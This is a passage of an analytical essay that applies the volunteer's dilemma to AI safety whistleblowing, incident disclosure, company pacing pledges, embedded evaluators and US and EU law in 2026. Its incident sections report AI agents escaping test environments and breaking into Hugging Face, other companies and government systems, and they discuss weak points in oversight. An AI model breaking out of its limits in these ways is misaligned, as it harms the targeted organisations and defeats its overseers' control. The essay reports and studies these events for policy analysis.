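Kokotajlo and Saunders told TIME that even after OpenAI's concession, broad confidentiality agreements still made it risky for staff to discuss their concerns. In June 2024 they and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, let staff take concerns to board members, regulators and watchdog groups, and promise not to retaliate against employees who went public after those channels failed. The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they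 feared were not yet illegal.

### Two departures in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues say that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. Her former colleagues can't tell whether it was retaliation either, so they have to guess how much they would lose by objecting (c in the model). Even if OpenAI's account is true, the timing may have raised their estimate.

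Jacob Coxon's cost is easier to measure. He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its shares vest after six, so he gave up all his equity there. He kept his equity in OpenAI. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already secured their shares.

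Coxon used his sacrifice as an argument, saying that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". In the volunteer's dilemma, the sacrifice c is a pure loss, but Coxon's may have made his warning more believable. If so, a larger sacrifice can be the better choice, provided it raises the chance of being heeded by a larger factor than it raises c.

His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. He revealed no particular incident, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. Hubinger publicly agreed with him and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hubinger's warning, coming so soon after the first, does not look like free riding.

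A week later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that alarm had grown after the resignation. Senators were discussing a law that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable precautions. But company leaders had also called for a slower pace in the meantime, and OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems in July, so it is unclear how much Coxon contributed. President Trump suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

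Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted that his resignation would not slow the race by itself and saw it as one more insider's voice. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he called for coordination between companies and possibly a temporary pause. The volunteer's dilemma assumes that people act for the result. But somebody who thinks the work is wrong has a reason to stop doing it whether or not anyone listens, and that reason does not weaken as the number of colleagues grows.

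### More than a thousand signatures

Six weeks before Coxon left, employees of the largest AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition to Washington mentioned in the previous section. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

Signing a letter with so many others is an extreme form of cost sharing, and many of the signatories were leaders at their companies. They included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, and senior research leaders at Meta and Google. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google had not yet responded. Neither that article nor The Decoder's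 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions retaliation against any signatory. But both appeared soon after the launch, before a missed promotion or a quiet reassignment would have happened.

Cost sharing alone cannot explain why so many employees signed. In Weesie and Franzen's model of split costs, people stop joining once somebody else is likely to act. Even if the total cost were a thousandth of what each person gains, a very large group would average only about nine volunteers. So the employees must have thought that each extra signature added something, or they wanted to be on the list for its own sake.

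John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That takes more than one signature. A thousand can show a worried employee that her colleagues are worried too, which remedies pluralistic ignorance.

The wording also made the letter easier to sign. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, avoided the word "pause" and did not spell out the threat to human survival. People could therefore sign without agreeing on much. One Google employee signed although he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. The letter revealed nothing confidential, so signing it did not breach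 the agreements that worried the signatories of 2024.

Jan Leike is on the list as an Anthropic employee. He had left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that its safety culture had taken a "backseat" to new products. A researcher whom competitors want to hire can criticise an employer and still have a career, so c is lower for that researcher than for a colleague with fewer offers.

### Staying inside and keeping quiet

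Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, signed the 2026 letter but had publicly criticised the 2024 letter. He argued then that safety work depends on everyone trusting their colleagues to keep confidences, and that the letter damaged this trust. If companies respond to disclosures by showing sensitive results to fewer people, fewer employees may be able to raise the next alarm. TIME replied that Achiam's argument depends partly on the company's leaders behaving responsibly.

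Some safety researchers who stay at the companies give other reasons for restraint. A public statement may go unnoticed, and if it is noticed, it may annoy the people whose cooperation they need. Companies let staff talk to journalists on the understanding that they will be careful, and anyone who isn't may lose permission to speak at all. These researchers think they reduce the danger more by doing research and influencing decisions than by repeating a warning that famous scientists have already given, and they may prefer to circulate an internal memo. Some also think a halt to AI development would be unwise or politically impossible, so they are not hiding their views when they don't call for one.

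The point about famous scientists is free riding in the game's sense, because somebody else has already borne the cost of the warning. The point about influence is different because Diekmann's c falls only on the volunteer, whereas everyone loses if a researcher gives up influence that makes AI safer. Keeping quiet could then be the unselfish choice. But it also protects her salary and shares, so neither she nor anyone else can easily tell which motive decided it.

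Researchers on the other side reply that an outsider's warning is a poor substitute for one from an employee. Legislators look to the companies' own staff to judge whether the danger is real, and may be reassured by their silence. On this view, safety researchers have a particular responsibility because companies cite their work as a reason development can continue. If even a dozen respected people at one company spoke out, their colleagues could find it easier to do the same, whether or not a halt followed.

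Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning while leading alignment science at Anthropic, which suggests that employees can speak out with few consequences. But his chief executive had already signed a public letter about the same danger, and an employee of a less sympathetic company could not count on the same tolerance.

The public cases cannot give a volunteering rate because the number of people who keep quiet is unknown. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press but "express fear privately", though this is one man's report of private conversations and gives no number. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter. The volunteering rate would be 65% if 20 employees in total shared their concerns, but less than 1% if 2,000 did.

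The record is also missing people who did raise an alarm. An employee who persuades her manager to fix a problem may never appear in the press. Others leave without explanation. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and left the following spring. When TIME published its article that June, he had not said why he left, so he cannot be counted as either a volunteer or someone who held back.

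### Laws that lower the cost

Whistleblower laws reduce c by forbidding retaliation and compensating people who suffer it, but many cover only reports of illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment, as one did in July 2026, and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether current US law would have protected her.

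The table compares a California law, the European Union's rules and a bill before the US Congress. The last row draws on *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a clause-by-clause analysis by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and want to strengthen it.

| Measure | Who is covered | Which disclosures count | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the law, or a danger from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), reported inside the company or to the authorities | Contractors, staff in other roles, smaller dangers, statements to the press |
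| EU AI Act, which applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive from August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the Act, reported to the employer or an authority, or in public under strict conditions such as imminent danger | Dangers that break no rule in the Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet passed | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and substantial and specific dangers to which the company has not responded appropriately, reported inside the company, to regulators or to Congress | Public statements, staff of outside evaluators, breaches of state law, visa status |

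Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which employees the law covers and weakened its safeguards. Coxon trained models rather than assessing their risks, so the law would probably not have covered him. The EU rules cover many more people, but they take effect through member states' national laws and may not help someone employed in San Francisco.

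The federal bill would help some of the people described above much more than others. Coxon resigned and published his warning on X, so the bill would not have helped him. It would bar a company from using a contract to stop Kokotajlo reporting a covered danger to Congress, but he wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI in public. It would do most for someone like the safety executive, who raised her concerns internally. If those concerns met the bill's definition, she would only have to show that they contributed to her dismissal, and could then claim her job back and double back pay. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume retaliation when an employer punishes somebody within 90 days of a disclosure. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to prove that it fired her for another reason.

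Gitau and colleagues also criticise the condition that the company has failed to respond appropriately. The employee would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and an employer could point to almost any measure as a response. Double back pay may not cover the main loss, because senior staff can have more at stake in unvested shares than in salary, and courts have not settled whether such shares count towards back pay.

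The bill offers no rewards, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), whereas the US securities regulator can pay people who report fraud. A reward larger than the cost of reporting would remove the volunteer's dilemma, because each witness would want to be the one who reports. It could also encourage weak or false reports.

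Congress has moved slowly to protect AI whistleblowers. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote in support of it. Grassley said he introduced the bill because AI companies were allegedly using restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, the practice that Kokotajlo had resisted.

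In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from the same month, has its own whistleblower provisions. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 still described the bill as pending on 5 November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

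### Pooling disclosures

The non-profit Psst tries to reduce the risks of speaking out alone, and its approach does not depend on new laws. Workers can leave information in its encrypted online safe without publishing it. If several people deposit information about the same problem, Psst can help them come forward together.

Suppose two employees have seen the same evidence, and the safe releases it only if both make a deposit. An unmatched deposit does the depositor no harm. Neither employee can gain by leaving the job to the other, because one deposit is not enough. Depositing is therefore worthwhile whenever the benefit outweighs the harm of coming forward as a pair.

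With more witnesses, some free riding returns. Suppose five witnesses each gain 10 if the information comes out, and going public costs 5 alone or 2.5 each as part of a group. If they can only speak alone, at least one does so 58% of the time in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. If they use a safe that needs two deposits, each makes one with probability 0.51, and the information comes out 83% of the time. There is also an equilibrium in which nobody acts, as in other games that need two volunteers.

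These figures assume that depositing carries no risk and that Psst can recognise two accounts of the same problem. An employee who copies confidential documents into the safe may already be breaking her contract, and the safe gives her no legal protection of its own. Matching also does not help when only one person has seen the evidence, as may happen with the results of a restricted test.

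## AI developers and governments: who acts first

A company has the results of its restricted tests, even if few of its employees see them. It can also stop the work, which no employee can do alone, and a government can stop every company within its borders. The volunteer's dilemma explains a company's or government's inaction only if others could have acted in its place, one actor would have been enough, and it held back because others might act.

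### Reporting an incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers. Disclosure meant admitting a breach, which can drive customers away, but as the victim Hugging Face also had the most to gain from exposing the attack. One report was enough to make the attack public, and nobody who knew about it seems to have left the reporting to someone else.

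Over the next two months, AI companies reported several incidents of their own. Most of the dates below come from a chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it reported | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models had broken into three organisations | Its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs |
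| 5 August | Meta | Its model had broken into another company during a security firm's tests | KTVU mentions no earlier press inquiry |
| 10 September | OpenAI | It told the Australian government that its agents had gained access to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | It had known since August |
| 18 September | Google | Its model had broken into three companies in May | The Wall Street Journal had asked about it |

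Anthropic's report came nine days after OpenAI's. A free rider would have had less reason to speak by then, because the public already knew that AI agents could escape from a test. But OpenAI's announcement probably also made it easier to speak, since the second company to admit such a failure attracts less blame than the first. A company that knew of an incident and foresaw this would have had a reason to wait. If Google knew in May what its model had done, it may have been waiting for that reason, or it may have hoped nobody would ever ask.

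The later reports also gave the public evidence that the problem may be common to the industry, which one company's disclosure cannot show. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that dismissing the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure would be a mistake, and that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them.

In most of these incidents, only the company, or the company and the victim, could have made the report. A company cannot free ride when nobody else can report. If it stays silent, either it thinks speaking would do it more harm than good, or it is still finding out what happened. OpenAI took between ten days and six weeks to tell the Australian government, depending on when in August it learned of the access. In early September its head of strategic futures told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents,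 and that he would prefer to have one.

Reporting an incident may since have become riskier for developers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". If states can use a company's own reports against it, other companies will be slower to report incidents, unless they expect a heavier penalty for hiding them.

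Outsiders can sometimes raise an alarm without the company's help, but they may not be able to trace the source. In September, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### Restraint by one company

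When a danger comes from one company's model, that company can avert it by holding the model back, and no rival can do so in its place. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause training, and the company paused again in September after another incident. On 28 September it halted the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers voiced concerns about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI bore the burden of these delays, which were enough to deal with the danger from its own models. But they did not prevent a rival from training a model with similar faults, and a company that worries mainly about its rivals' models is in a race.

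Anthropic reasoned this way in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a clear lead over its competitors.

Anthropic still showed restraint after dropping the promise. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so. This is consistent with the new policy, because Anthropic had a lead to give up.

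In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps that differ in how many parties must act. First, Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would have to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, which he said would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He considered evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so the first step would make the other two easier to trust.

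In the volunteer's dilemma, one player's commitment gives the others a reason to hold back. But Altman pledged on the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, also cites supportive posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Posting support required little of them, but it makes sense in a race, where evaluators at one company do not check the others and a company loses less by admitting evaluators if its rivals do too.

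Amodei also thinks a company benefits from going first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, volunteering brings a company better staff, and its net cost may be small or negative. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to set a good example pushes its rivals to race as well.

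### Six weeks and fourteen days

The second essay, published on 30 November, announced a greater sacrifice. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls this delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that no incident prompted it.

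UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others would follow. Smaller research projects continued, so the company would recover part of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Tech Trenches doubts that the delay should count for much. Anthropic is the only source for both the original start date of training and the actual one. In October, it had already included the delay among the risks to investors in the documents for its stock market listing. Its new products came out on schedule. Shares rose by about 7% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of it. Tech Trenches still accepts that there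 was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

A second commitment shows more clearly how much Anthropic will do alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei wants the law to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait alone for roughly a fifth of the time it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. It is offering to do more if others do, as a player in an assurance game would, whereas a free rider does less when others do more.

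Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI could become. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), they also said that developers should prove their safety measures before building more intelligent systems. Each company was again asking for a rule that would bind its competitors.

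### Who asks whom

The companies' larger proposals depend on governments, and the US government has mostly returned the request or pointed to China.

| Who asked, in 2026 | Whom they asked | What they wanted | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of AI companies, July | US government | Support for an international framework for slowing development | No binding framework |
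| Amodei, September | Governments | A requirement that other leading developers admit outside evaluators | Six companies made voluntary promises |
| Trump administration, September | AI companies | That they police themselves | Anthropic and OpenAI brought in evaluators |
| Center for American Progress, September | US and Chinese governments | Talks on moderating the speed of development | A hotline for reporting incidents |
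| Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, November | US government | Legal limits on the most advanced AI | A White House adviser rejected Amodei's plan |

President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing. Each signatory bears the cost of its own controls and breaks no law by neglecting them.

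Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. The force's stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. When Amodei asked for legislation in November, the White House adviser David Sacks called his plan regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competition.

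Bessent, who had said America could not pause because China would not, also led the American side in AI talks with China. Before the September session, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both countries to share their fears of losing control of AI and to begin discussing how to moderate its development. The hotline could help each government learn of an incident sooner, but it does not limit what either country builds.

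In *America First*, mtslive asks whether the United States could slow AI alone, since no other country can produce a frontier model. If that is right, the US government could act without waiting for any other. The argument depends on how soon China could catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but in his first essay he hoped to gain a year or two for work on alignment. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a pause of that length would use up the whole lead, so it would require either China's agreement or a way to slow its progress. He favours keeping controls on exports to China.

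Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market, and fine a developer that refuses. The American accord includes no such power. The Commission could be a volunteer in the game's sense if a developer changed a model everywhere to keep selling it in Europe. But a developer could instead leave the European market and keep training the model in the United States. Europeans would then lose the use of the model and still be exposed to the danger.

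California's lawsuit is closer to Diekmann's game. Other American states could perhaps have sued OpenAI, but each would have had to pay for its own case, and one successful suit might change how the company works everywhere. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, is also the obvious state to go first, like the low-cost player in the laboratory games. Whether the other states held back for that reason is unknown.

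### Naming someone to raise the alarm

When a group names one member to act, it replaces the mixed equilibrium, in which each member might act but possibly no one does, with a pure one, in which the named member acts and the others know they do not need to. For AI, that member could be an evaluator inside a company, a government institute, or a company with a legal duty to report.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

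An evaluator who often misses or withholds bad news can make matters worse, because employees may leave the reporting to her. Suppose that any of five employees could report a danger, and that reporting it would harm an employee half as much as a report from anyone would benefit them. Everyone knows how likely the evaluator is to find the danger and report it. An employee will report only if there is at least an even chance that nobody else, including the evaluator, will.

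| Chance that the evaluator reports | Chance that each employee reports | Chance that somebody reports |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 16% | 58% |
| 30% | 8% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% |

In this example, the evaluator raises the chance of a report only if she is more than 58% likely to report, so she alone must be more reliable than the five employees were as a group without her. The employees' reports might still be worth more than the model allows, for instance because two independent reports are more convincing than one.

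An evaluator can also help by listening to staff. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, and OpenAI's rules for its assessors provide for discussions with employees. If a private conversation cut the cost of speaking to a tenth of the benefit, at least one of the five would speak 94% of the time, even if the evaluator found nothing herself. The interviews help only if she is free to pass on what she hears.

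### Access, independence and power

An evaluator's chance of finding a danger depends on her access. At Anthropic, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but Krell notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

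Under OpenAI's narrower arrangement, assessors receive the material that each project needs. Apollo Research's six-person team will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He thinks it may satisfy the White House accord, which sets a weaker standard.

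Independence affects whether an evaluator will report what she finds. If she depends on a company for access or income, she may lose them by publishing bad news, and this raises her c just as the threat of dismissal raises an employee's. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, and that the companies choose their own reviewers. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which has more than 100 signatories, calls for conditions meant to lower c. It asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

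The agreements meet some of these conditions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and although it can require narrow redactions, METR may publicly question them. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, still needs approval to publish. Apollo Research writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This would at least warn employees and legislators not to rely on the work too much. Transluce, which published its suspicions about the Canadian attack as an outsider, will now work under OpenAI's rules on publication.

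Even a well-informed and independent evaluator may lack the power to change anything, because it can publish its findings but the companies decide whether to continue training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

Government institutes do not depend on the companies for money. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it has no legal power to demand access or stop a release. In the United States, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine models before their public release. An institute also answers to a government, which may care more about staying ahead of other countries than about slowing its own companies.

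A legal duty to report incidents falls on the developer, which is usually the first to know about them. Because a company cannot pass this duty to a rival, it cannot free ride. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the Commission. Amodei proposes a similar duty in American law, as well as risk assessments before a company trains each new model or uses it internally.

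But a company cannot report what it has not noticed, and a reporting duty gives it a reason not to look. Anthropic found its three break-ins by going back through old test runs. Mandatory audits would address this by making someone else responsible for looking. According to Axios, Bores accused the industry of lobbying against such rules and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

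Amodei's proposed law would also let a government agency block the training or release of a dangerous model. An evaluator's report could then lead to a halt. Because the rule would apply to every American developer, none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it. The agency would have no authority over developers in China.
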